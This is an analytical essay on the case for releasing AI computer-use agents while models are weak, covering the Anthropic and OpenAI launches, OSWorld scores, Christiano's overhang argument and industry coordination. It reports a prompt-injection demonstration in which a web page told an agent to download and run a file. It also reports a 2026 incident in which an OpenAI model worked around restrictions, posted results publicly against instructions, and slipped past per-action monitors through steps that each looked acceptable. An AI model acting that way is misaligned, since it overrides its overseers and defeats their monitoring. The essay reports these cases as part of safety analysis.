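# The argument for releasing AI agents early, while models are still weak

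## The first computer-use agents and the reasons given for releasing them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, running commands or sending messages, to complete a task with limited supervision. While a chatbot can recommend a restaurant, an agent can also open the booking site and reserve the table. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a looser description in January 2025, saying that people give these systems a task "and they go off and do it". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded the remark in *Introducing Operator* and called the term "agent" notoriously vague.

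Two companies released general-purpose agents to the public within about three months, Anthropic with a feature named computer use in October 2024 and OpenAI with Operator in January 2025. Both companies admitted that their agents were unreliable, and they released them anyway partly for safety reasons. The early-release argument is that companies should release agents while models are weak, so that everyone learns about the risks while mistakes do little damage. Critics answer that early release makes autonomy normal and builds it into products and habits before the dangerous models arrive.

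### How computer use works

Computer use is an agent's ability to operate ordinary software by reading the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Before the first computer-use agents, developers had mostly connected models to software through custom-built tools. A model that can use a screen doesn't need these tools, because nearly every program already has a screen interface for people.

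A computer-use agent works in a loop. The user types a task, and the software around the model sends the model the task and a screenshot. The model generates text describing what the screen shows and what to do next, then returns a command, such as clicking a point, typing text or scrolling down. The software carries out the command and sends back a new screenshot. The loop repeats until the model marks the task as complete or needs something from the user. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) calls the stages perception, reasoning and action.

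Claude already had most of the abilities it needed to use a computer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that it had been able to analyse images since March 2024. Anthropic then trained it to respond to a screenshot with a place to click or a key to press. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the model had to learn to count pixels accurately to aim the cursor. The company trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access, and the skill spread to other software faster than the researchers had expected.

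The model reads whatever is on the screen, including text written by strangers. This exposes it to prompt injection, an attack in which the agent treats text it reads as an instruction. Anthropic warned developers on the first day that Claude would sometimes follow commands on web pages or in images even when they conflicted with the user's instructions. Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, soon added a demonstration by Johann Rehberger in which a web page simply told the agent to download a file and launch it.

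### The two launches

Both releases were public previews, meaning public releases with a label such as "beta" or "research preview", but they reached different people. Anthropic released its preview to developers through the programming interface they already used to build on its models. Willison found that developers had to supply the computer. He ran Anthropic's demonstration kit in a container, an isolated environment on his own machine, and asked Claude to go to his website and search for pelicans. Claude did this on the first try. It then compiled and ran small programs, but failed at a Sudoku.

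Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) listed six companies, including Replit and DoorDash, that were already trying computer use on tasks requiring dozens or even hundreds of steps. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, and advised developers to start with low-risk tasks. Amodei later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that nobody could leave the model running on a computer for minutes at a time, and that this was one reason for not releasing it directly to consumers.

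OpenAI released its agent to consumers, but only to subscribers in the United States to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. They had nothing to install, since OpenAI ran the browser on its own machines. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) described filling out forms and ordering groceries, with the user confirming significant actions, and announced plans to extend access to cheaper subscriptions. In OpenAI's own trials, which gave the agent ten attempts at each task, it succeeded ten times at building a playlist of 1990s songs, three times at finding a suitable townhouse in Seattle, and four times at formatting a short text in an unfamiliar editor.

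Both companies also used a broader test, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which measures how many ordinary computer tasks an agent completes. It has 369 tasks in programs for browsing, email, office work and image editing, and scripts check the state of the machine at the end of each task. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the right response is to say so. Computer science students who had not seen the software before scored 72.36%, and the median task took them under two minutes. The best model tested in the 2024 paper scored 12.24%.

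Claude scored 14.9% at launch using only screenshots, and 22.0% when Anthropic allowed it more steps. OpenAI reported 38.1% for the model behind Operator and used 22.0% as the score to beat. The 22.0% score is the fairer comparison because OpenAI's model also did better with more steps. OpenAI's model still failed about three tasks in five.

These scores count finished tasks and leave out any damage done by failed attempts. While Anthropic was filming its launch demonstrations, Claude clicked the wrong thing, stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports how often such errors occurred when the company tested the model on 100 typical requests, before adding safeguards. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo, and the other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with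 the wrong date.

Agents were weak by this measure for less than two years after Anthropic's launch, so the argument for releasing them while weak held only for that long. R&D World (2026) compiled figures from the companies' own documents in June 2026, twenty months after the launch, and listed Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. Both models clearly outscored the students, although the comparison with the launch scores is not exact because Xie and colleagues corrected the test in 2025. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes the current test, which is a separate one, as 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each.

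### What each company said

Anthropic wrote that it was "likely better to introduce computer use now", while its models needed only the safeguards of AI Safety Level 2, than to add it for the first time to a model with much more serious risks. This would let the company start working on any safety problems "before the stakes are too high". Amodei made the same point on the Lex Fridman Podcast, qualifying it with "probably".

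Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are sets of required safeguards that become stricter as the danger a model could pose increases. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published a week before the launch, compares them to laboratory biosafety levels and puts chess programs at level 1. Every Claude model was then at level 2. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model would require stronger safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction, or if it could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The company set no fixed threshold for cyberattacks but continued to assess the risk.

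"Level 2" meant that Anthropic saw no catastrophic risk. It did not cover deleted files, fraud or misdirected payments, the harms a clumsy agent with a browser is most likely to cause. Anthropic wrote that its main concerns about computer use were present-day harms.

Anthropic also claimed that computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has, and does not fundamentally add to them. If that is right, a model that cannot help build a weapon in conversation could not do so by operating a computer either, and the launch was about as safe as the underlying model. But Amodei acknowledged on the Lex Fridman Podcast that once a model has dangerous knowledge, computer use may be what "unbounds" it. On this view, computer use becomes more dangerous as the models that have it become more dangerous.

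OpenAI presented the preview as part of iterative deployment, its name for releasing successive systems and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. "By gathering real-world feedback, we can refine safety measures", it wrote. OpenAI kept exposure small by limiting who could use the agent and what the agent would do. It did not argue in the launch documents that the stakes were low.

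OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards a release needs. Under the version in force at the time, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or below. OpenAI rated Operator medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy.

Operator's low rating for autonomy partly reflected its trouble reading the screen. OpenAI tested whether the agent could acquire resources for itself. It managed to rent a powerful processor online in 60% of attempts but created a Bitcoin wallet in only 10%, against 86% for GPT-4o, the older model on which OpenAI had built it. Operator had to read long random strings off the screen and got characters wrong.

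The two reasons overlap less than they seem to. Anthropic's applies only while models are weak, so anyone who accepts it should want to know when models stop being weak. OpenAI's would by itself justify releasing a model of any strength, so the limit has to come from the Preparedness Framework. Both companies also wanted feedback for ordinary commercial reasons. Anthropic said it was releasing early to get feedback from developers and expected the capability to improve rapidly, and OpenAI promised businesses higher conversion rates, meaning more visitors who end up buying. These commercial reasons don't make the safety reasons insincere, but the launches would have been attractive to both companies without the safety reasons.

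### The argument as a set of premises

Neither company set the argument out in full. A reconstruction that fits what both wrote needs five premises:

1. Capable agents are coming, whatever any one company decides.
2. Weak agents do little harm.
3. Real use reveals risks that testing misses.
4. The lessons carry over to strong agents.
5. Releasing weak agents does not itself make the later risks worse.

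If all five hold, releasing agents while models are weak is better than waiting. None has to hold perfectly, but the lessons have to outweigh the harm and side effects.

Premise 1 sets the alternative that early release is compared with. Anthropic compared introducing computer use now with introducing it later, in a riskier model, and did not consider never adding it. Someone who thinks society could do without such agents, or delay them for a long time, will find that comparison unfair.

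Premise 2 considers the risk per task rather than the total harm across all tasks. OpenAI estimated that asking users to confirm important actions cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If it cut serious errors by the same proportion, their rate would fall from five in a hundred to about one in two hundred. A single user can tolerate that rate, but over millions of tasks it would mean many misdirected emails, some of them sent to people who never chose to use an agent.

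The best support for premise 3 at the time of the launches came from OpenAI. Its outside testers had to avoid causing real harm, so they often used mock websites and mailboxes, and the company acknowledged that their findings might miss the worst real-world risks. It cited this as its reason for releasing a limited preview with close monitoring. This is a good argument for some real-world use, though a closed trial with consenting organisations might provide much of the same information.

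Premise 4 had the weakest support. Once a model sees better, it stops misreading characters, and what people learned from those errors is no longer useful. Amodei himself told the Lex Fridman Podcast that precautions such as sandboxing (confining a model to a closed environment) would stop making sense at level 4, where a model might be able to escape any sandbox. Lessons about prompt injection seem more likely to last, because a stronger agent will still have to read text written by strangers.

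The launch documents contain no argument for premise 5, but they do include details that would worry a critic. When OpenAI launched its agent, it already had partnerships with delivery, ticketing and travel companies. It also planned to build the agent into ChatGPT, which it did that July.

The positions in this debate differ over which premises hold. People who defend early release as a way of learning need all five to be roughly true. Those who argue from competition rely on premise 1 and need early release to teach only modest lessons, since on their view the agents would arrive anyway. Critics who fear that autonomy will become normal can accept the first four premises and reject the conclusion by denying premise 5. Some would release weak agents now but want the company to state in advance what would show that premise 2 no longer held, and what it would do then.

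## The case for early release as a way of learning

People who defend early release as a way of learning believe that some of an agent's failures appear only when people give it real work. Testers can look only for failures they have thought of, but users, attackers and other companies' software will create situations that no tester anticipated. The defenders would rather meet those situations with an agent whose mistakes do little harm. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, weeks after the company released Operator, is the fullest statement of this view. It says that making advanced AI safe "demands engaging with reality".

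### Continuous and discontinuous worlds

OpenAI's argument starts from a forecast about how AI will develop. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive in one decisive moment. In that discontinuous world, today's systems would teach developers little about AGI, and developers could only practise for it by treating weak systems with far more caution than they deserve. OpenAI gave this as its reason for at first withholding GPT-2, its 2019 language model, though Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting that history.

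OpenAI now expects a continuous world, in which the first AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. Each system resembles the one before it, so developers learn how to make the next one safe by watching the current one in use. Holding a system back then makes safety worse, because developers lose the evidence they need for its successor. In such a world, OpenAI wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company added that people who expected a sudden jump to AGI saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

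Learning from early release requires more than predictable progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long worried about advanced AI, pointed out in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that predictability is no comfort if the predicted change is extreme. The argument works only if each system fails in roughly the ways its predecessor did, and if people have enough time between systems to act on what they learned.

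OpenAI conceded that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also expected that the risks of some future models might outweigh their benefits. In that case, it might release them only to trusted users, or release tools the AI had made but not the AI itself. OpenAI's version of the argument therefore doesn't extend to general release of models that are too risky, and the company relied on its Preparedness Framework to help decide which models those are.

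Brundage's other complaint was that the post tilted the burden of proof at OpenAI towards releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He was the first-named author of the company's 2022 account of what it had learned from deployment, so he was hardly opposed to learning that way.

### Failures that tests miss

That account, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), is dated, but it contains the best early evidence for the position. OpenAI began giving developers access to GPT-3, a model that only produced text, in June 2020. It had worried most about organised campaigns to spread political disinformation, and had built its rules and detection systems largely around risks it could foresee. It then caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including producing spam for dubious medical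 products and acting out racist fantasies.

OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot study, the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and the company came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the greater risk. It also found that academic tests were a poor guide to the misuse it was seeing, so it built its own. Some of the academic tests, for instance, measured only one narrow kind of bias, and others used multiple-choice questions although customers were asking the model to write.

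OpenAI also reported that safety work had improved its commercial product. Developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a set of models trained to follow instructions as part of the company's long-term safety research, over the original GPT-3. OpenAI warned, however, that safety work would not always make a product better.

These changes corrected a mistaken forecast, and it's hard to see how OpenAI would have made all of them by reasoning alone. But GPT-3 could not take actions, and OpenAI was evaluating its own work and had not published statistics on incidents. Access was also narrow for most of the period. GPT-3 started as a private beta, and OpenAI studied longer outputs with a small number of customers. The lesson about the length cap therefore came from the kind of limited trial that critics of early release would often accept.

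OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work alone for very long periods and gave to some of its staff under monitoring. The model worked around restrictions OpenAI had placed on it, and in one case it posted results publicly despite instructions to share them only inside the company. The existing tests had not caught this behaviour. Many of the company's controls judged one action at a time, so the model could reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

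OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt the work. When it replayed a small set of the earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

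OpenAI concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The experience supports the claim that use reveals failures that tests miss, but it is much weaker support for releasing weak agents to the public, because OpenAI learned all of this from its own staff. OpenAI also could not have learned this from weaker agents, since earlier models gave up when they met such restrictions.

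### Attackers and researchers

A public product also attracts people who want to break it. A company can hire only a limited number of testers for a limited time, but anyone with access to the product can attack it for as long as they like. Security researchers do it for reputation or rewards, and criminals do it for money. When a researcher publishes an attack, the product's maker and every other company building something similar can work on a defence.

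Johann Rehberger used a web page to get Anthropic's computer use agent to download and launch a file. A working attack like this gives developers something more specific to defend against than Anthropic's general warning did. Rehberger didn't need an invitation from Anthropic, which is the advantage of a public preview over a closed trial, where the company chooses who takes part.

Unlike researchers, criminals don't disclose the effective attacks they find. They also have little reason to attack an agent that few people use and that nobody has connected to a bank account. If few attacks are reported during a preview, the reason may only be that the agent was not yet worth attacking. OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in 2022, when it asked what kinds of safety incidents it might still be failing to detect.

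### Time for society to adapt

The first two mechanisms improve the agent. Early release is also supposed to improve the institutions around it, and OpenAI wrote that iterative deployment would "give society time to adapt to changes". A shop that has never received an order from an agent has no reason to decide who pays when the order is wrong. Once orders arrive, the shop has to write a rule, its bank has to decide how to treat disputed payments, and eventually a court or a legislature may have to settle the matter. This takes time, and it goes better if the first disputes are over small purchases such as groceries.

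Sam Altman has offered some evidence that adaptation is slow. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that he expected GPT-4 to disrupt business quickly in 2023 and was wrong, because people kept buying from the same companies and working in the same ways. He still handles his email by hand, although OpenAI's agent Codex could do much of it. He was grateful for this inertia and thought it would make the transition "smoother and slower".

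If habits and laws take years to change, people need to start adapting years before agents become powerful, which favors early release. But people adapt to the technology they encounter, and not many shops or legislatures will change their rules because of an unreliable agent that only developers or $200-a-month subscribers can use. Serious adaptation may begin only when agents work well, and by then mistakes will do more harm.

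Altman has openly acknowledged that adapting to AI will involve some harm. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening because of AI* (2026) covers an interview he gave to Politico that autumn, in which he said some bad things would happen "as society figures out the resilience". He included hacks, scams and misuse, but excluded catastrophic risks such as a serious loss of control. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longstanding critic of the industry, read this as telling the public to put up with harm so that AI companies could become rich and powerful. His complaint is a strong one wherever the people harmed are not the ones who benefit.

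### Avoiding a sudden jump

A deployment overhang is the gap between what existing models could do and what people allow them or use them to do. If companies keep improving their models but never let them act, the gap grows with every new model, and nobody outside the companies notices. Then somebody closes it, perhaps a company that needs revenue or an outside developer who writes the missing software, and several years of improvements reach the public at once. Releasing agents early closes the gap in small steps.

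Claude's score on OSWorld rose from 14.9% to 85.0% in twenty months, and people who used the successive versions saw the improvement in steps. If every company had held computer use back until the end of that period, the public would have gone straight from having no such agents to having agents that outscored people on the test. Progress that is gradual inside a company can still be sudden for the public, so whether the public lives in OpenAI's continuous world depends partly on how often companies release new versions.

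### Christiano's overhang argument

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano (2023) gave a numerical version of the overhang argument. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had helped set up ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous capabilities. He mainly argued that such teams should publish what they learn about agents built from language models, even if doing so speeds up progress. In support, he argued that faster progress on agents might do no harm on balance, and might even help.

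His concern was agent design, the software and prompting that turn a model into an agent. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and he reasoned that if they were spending only millions on agents, a small investment in agents later could suddenly make AI more capable. He called this neglected potential "dry tinder". Working on agents now uses up the easy improvements that investors would otherwise rush to fund later, so later progress is slower.

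Christiano guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day now, half of that day would be regained later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 of a day. He also thought that later days are worth more, because safety researchers can study dangerous behaviour directly once AI systems are very powerful. He guessed that a day then would be worth about two days now.

Christiano's reasoning implies that speeding up agents is worthwhile if *r* × *v* is greater than 1, where *r* is the fraction of a day lost now that is regained later, and *v* is the value of a later day compared with a day now. His guesses of 0.5 for *r* and 2 for *v* give exactly 1, the break-even point. He expected *v* to be higher for policy, because governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. If *v* were 4, speeding up agents would be worthwhile whenever *r* was above 0.25. Nobody has measured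 either number, and Christiano himself said it was ambiguous whether the net effect is good or bad.

A separate argument, that agents are a comparatively safe kind of AI, tipped him towards a positive view. He had in mind systems like AutoGPT, a 2023 program that repeatedly prompted a language model to plan and carry out the steps towards a goal. A person can read those steps. Better agent software also lets a smaller model do the job of a larger one, and he thought smaller models were less likely to be deceptively aligned, that is, to behave well in training while pursuing some other aim.

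The argument rests on several assumptions. The most important, which Christiano acknowledged, is that agents are a neglected area. Speeding up every kind of AI progress by a day brings powerful AI a day closer, so only work in neglected areas can make up the lost time. Agents may have been neglected in 2023, but by January 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI were selling models trained specifically to operate computers, which makes the assumption much harder to defend.

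One commenter questioned another assumption, expecting developers to stop building agents out of readable steps and instead train them end to end, rewarding the whole model for finishing long tasks in complicated environments. The commenter thought such agents would be among the hardest kinds of AI to inspect or align. Christiano replied that models were improving mostly by imitating human reasoning one step at a time, offered to bet on it, and revised the post to clarify that he meant better software around the model. The first computer-use agents combined elements of both approaches. OpenAI trained the model behind Operator partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, but the model still wrote out its reasoning before it acted.

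Another commenter observed that practice with weak agents also teaches developers how to build strong ones. The overhang shrinks, but developers can turn a more powerful model into a capable agent as soon as it arrives. A third commenter pointed out that trading time now for time later makes sense only if the next leap in capability is very unlikely to be catastrophic.

The comment most relevant to Anthropic and OpenAI distinguished agents that people would have built anyway from agents that they would not. Studying the first kind early, under control, is a clear gain. Building agents that would otherwise not have existed, or would have come much later, is not obviously a gain. Whether people would have built computer-use agents anyway depends on what competitors would have done.

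Christiano did not recommend what the two companies later did. He wrote that he would be "hesitant about deliberately accelerating LM agents to improve safety" and strongly discouraged anyone from trying, partly because successful agents would draw more money into AI and leave less time to react to risks. He was far more confident about sharing information on what models can do, guessing that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. Researchers can test an agent and publish the results without anyone releasing it as a product, so the part of his case that he held most firmly supports evaluation and openness.

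### Altman's defence in August 2026

Altman defended learning by deployment at length on David Senra's podcast on 23 August 2026. According to The Next Web, he argued that shipping to real users had helped OpenAI make more progress on safety than its critics expected. .TECH's *What Tech Founders Should Take From Sam Altman's Sit-Down With David Senra* paraphrases him as saying that companies make products safe the same way they make them good, by putting them into the world and watching where they break. *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), a summary by the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that he prefers real deployment, incident reports and repeated correction to reasoning in a closed laboratory, and that he treats ChatGPT's billion users as proof that the approach works.

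ChatGPT's record is relevant, but it comes mostly from conversation. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person usually has to act on it before anything happens, whereas an agent can act by itself. It is also difficult to know how much of the progress came from deployment, because training methods improved over the same years and there is no otherwise similar company that kept its models private to compare with OpenAI.

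Two of Altman's other remarks to Senra complicate his case. He said that failure teaches little in business, because ventures fail for many overlapping reasons and nobody can work out which one mattered. Learning by deployment depends on identifying the cause of a failure. A software company with a full log of what its agent did is better able to find the cause than a failed founder, though harm that builds up slowly across many users would be as hard to trace as Altman suggests. He also recalled that OpenAI went four and a half years without a product. According to .TECH, its researchers made do with internal leaderboards and demonstrations to eminent outsiders, so the company has some experience getting feedback without a public release.

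Altman also had a reason for release besides learning. He named two great risks: that people lose control of AI, and that power over it becomes concentrated in one company, model or person. Wide release helps with the second risk even if nobody learns anything from it.

Altman did not claim that the method would keep working unchanged. He told Senra that the smartest models were about as smart as the smartest people and would soon be smarter, that safety would get harder from there, and that OpenAI would have to decide when to delay development. It had already slowed a model called Astra. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reported that he went further in September, calling the coming generation of models "sobering for everybody" and tying OpenAI's pace to its progress on alignment and safety.

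### What the position has to show

The argument for early release needs evidence that developers learned things from public release that they would not have learned from a closed trial. OpenAI's two best-documented cases don't establish this, because one of the main lessons from GPT-3 came from a small pilot and the 2026 lessons came from staff. Attacks that uninvited outsiders such as Rehberger found on public products are better evidence.

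Early release also helps only if companies fix the weaknesses it reveals before agents become strong, and if those fixes still work on later models. Claude went from failing most OSWorld tasks to beating the students in only twenty months, so a weakness that took longer than that to fix was still there when the agents became strong. Anyone could check both conditions by listing the failures that previews revealed, noting when each company fixed them, and testing whether the fixes still worked on the next model. OpenAI's picture of a continuous world would have solid support if they mostly did, but if companies had to start again with each model, what they learned from previews was soon out of date.

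Discovering that an agent is dangerous also does little good unless the company is able and willing to pause it. OpenAI could pause its long-running model in 2026 without much trouble because only its own staff were using it. Pausing a public agent is harder because it cuts off paying customers and the businesses that have built on it.

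## The argument that competitors will release agents anyway

Someone who doubts that companies learn much from early release can still defend it by pointing to competition. If competitors will release agents anyway, a careful developer at the frontier can set norms for the others, gather evidence about safety, and have a say when governments write the rules. People usually associate this argument with Anthropic, but the company has used it much more clearly to defend building powerful AI than to defend releasing agents.

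### What Anthropic has said

Anthropic argued in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It warned that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI, but did not say there that rivals would release dangerous systems anyway. It also said that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

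Anthropic had already acted on that worry. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. But it went first with computer use, calling Claude 3.5 Sonnet the first frontier model to offer it in public beta. It put the next-best system's OSWorld score at 7.8%, about half of Claude's, and gave no competitive reason for the launch. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic accused Anthropic's leaders of leading early staff and investors to expect only "second-best" models, then releasing frontier ones without clearly acknowledging the change.

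The plainest wording of the competitive argument first circulated second-hand. In December 2025 a Hacker News commenter, kouteiheika, quoted a passage that described Anthropic's strategy as a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less. The passage cited *Core views*, which contains no such sentence. In January 2026 Anthropic used nearly the same words in its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) added that not building AI might simply put it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

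All of these statements are about building AI. A company can build a frontier model without releasing it, as Anthropic did in 2022, so the case for releasing an agent needs a further premise, presumably that a company must sell products to pay for its models and keep its influence. Andy Matuschak criticised *Core views* in his published notes, saying it did not discuss the strong incentives to accelerate that founders, funders and employees would face, or how Anthropic's conduct would affect other labs.

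### Three claims with different consequences

The competitive argument combines three claims: that a release changes nothing because another company would release an agent anyway, that it changes who sets the standard, and that a company that abstains loses influence it will need later. To test these claims, suppose a careful firm can release an agent today. A rival will release one in nine months if the firm abstains, but will hurry and release one in three months if the firm goes ahead.

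If the careful firm abstains, the public has one agent for 15 months of a two-year period. If it releases, the public has its agent for 24 months and the rival's for 21, which makes 45 agent-months, three times as many. Everyone else also loses nine months to prepare. The release would make no difference only if the rival were going to launch on the same day anyway. The extra exposure may still do little harm because the agents are weak, but then the argument depends mainly on their weakness, and competition adds little to it.

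To test the claim about standards, suppose each agent handles a million tasks a month. The careful firm's agent makes two serious errors per thousand tasks and the rival's makes ten. The totals over two years are:

| What happens | Careful firm's errors | Rival's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful firm abstains | 0 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| It releases, and the rival adopts its safeguards | 48,000 | 42,000 | 90,000 |
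| It releases, and the rival ignores them | 48,000 | 210,000 | 258,000 |

Going first reduces harm only if the rival's error rate falls below about 4.9 per thousand, so the rival has to cut its rate by more than half in response to the careful firm's example. A smaller cut is enough if the careful firm takes customers from the rival, but a larger one is needed if the rival would have added safeguards without that example.

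Gaining influence over future laws could justify a release even in the bad case, where it adds 108,000 errors. If a future law would prevent a million errors, the release is worthwhile once it raises the chance of that law by about 11 percentage points. Nobody can measure how much a release changes that chance, and a company has an incentive to overestimate its own influence. Only the influence added by this one release counts, and Anthropic was already a leading developer before it released computer use.

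A company can't rely fully on both of the first two claims. If rivals would do the same thing at the same time, a careful company makes no difference, good or bad. But if its care does make a difference, its decision to release does too.

### What rivals did after Anthropic's launch

Google showed a browser agent called Project Mariner to a small group of testers in December 2024, during the three months between Anthropic's launch and OpenAI's. The following May, Google opened the agent to subscribers on its most expensive American plan.

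This quick succession could mean that the rivals were about to launch anyway, or that Anthropic's launch made them hurry. The evidence suggests that OpenAI was already well advanced. The Information had reported in February 2024 that OpenAI was developing software to take over a user's device, and OpenAI would have struggled to train and test a model that scored 38.1% on OSWorld from scratch in three months. The 7.8% that Anthropic gave for the next-best system was therefore a poor indication of how capable competitors' unreleased systems were.

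OpenAI would very likely have released an agent sometime in 2025 even without Anthropic's example, but it is much less clear whether it would have done so in January. Anthropic brought public computer use forward by about three months if OpenAI's schedule didn't change, and by more if OpenAI hurried.

How much losing those months matters depends on what people would have done with them. Amodei argued in September 2026 that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to act coherently as agents, and studying them to learn about alignment was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. By that reasoning, losing a few months in 2024 probably set safety research back less than losing them in 2026 would. But the same reasoning also weakens the case for releasing weak agents to learn about strong ones.

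There is little sign that Anthropic set the standard by going first. It built automated classifiers that flag computer use and check whether it is causing harm. OpenAI used a hosted browser and confirmation requests, which suited a product for consumers, who need more protection than developers do. Anthropic's safeguards may therefore have had no influence on OpenAI's.

There is better evidence that companies copy each other's safety practices in general. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described how a "Race to the Top" works in hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon become more interested in the practice. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported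 in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI would match the commitment.

OpenAI copied a published promise there, and Anthropic didn't have to launch a product to make it. Amodei thinks a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards, which partly supports the claim about influence. He also acknowledged that being ahead speeds up the field, and denied that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

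### The rival-release clause

OpenAI wrote a version of the competitive argument into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months after launching Operator. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

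In a similar footnote to its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. In that case, it promised to press the US government for regulation.

The reasoning is sound for some dangers. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from one model, a second model that gives the same instructions adds little danger. But the reasoning works badly for the everyday harms of agents, because those add up. If one company's agent sends an email to the wrong person, a misdirected email from another company's agent is no less harmful. Most of these harms are also too small to fall under either policy, so neither provision would have justified releasing a weak agent.

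The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer offers limited protection, because if several companies adopted it, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. Two companies could also each decide that the other was the reckless one. The duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly is a better protection, because it lets outsiders challenge the company's account of what its rival did.

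### Competition as a reason to coordinate

Critics can accept that competitors would release agents anyway and see this as a reason for a binding agreement instead of early release. If every company would rather wait but fears losing ground, such an agreement would make them all better off. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, follows this reasoning. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

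A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gave a numerical version of the case against stopping alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and only 60% when a rival does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But if moving slowly together had a 90% chance, racing would be the second-best option, and a company that believed these numbers should work hard to get an agreement.

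By autumn 2026 the leading companies were publicly asking for coordination. Amodei's September essay proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to outside evaluators. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, all backed the essay within nine hours, though Hassabis said the details needed work. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman also called for common standards among labs and for cooperation between the United States and China on safety rules.

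Acting on this agreement was legally risky. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei thought some safety discussions between companies would need an antitrust waiver. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day the company confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The consumers based their case almost entirely on the executives' public statements. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

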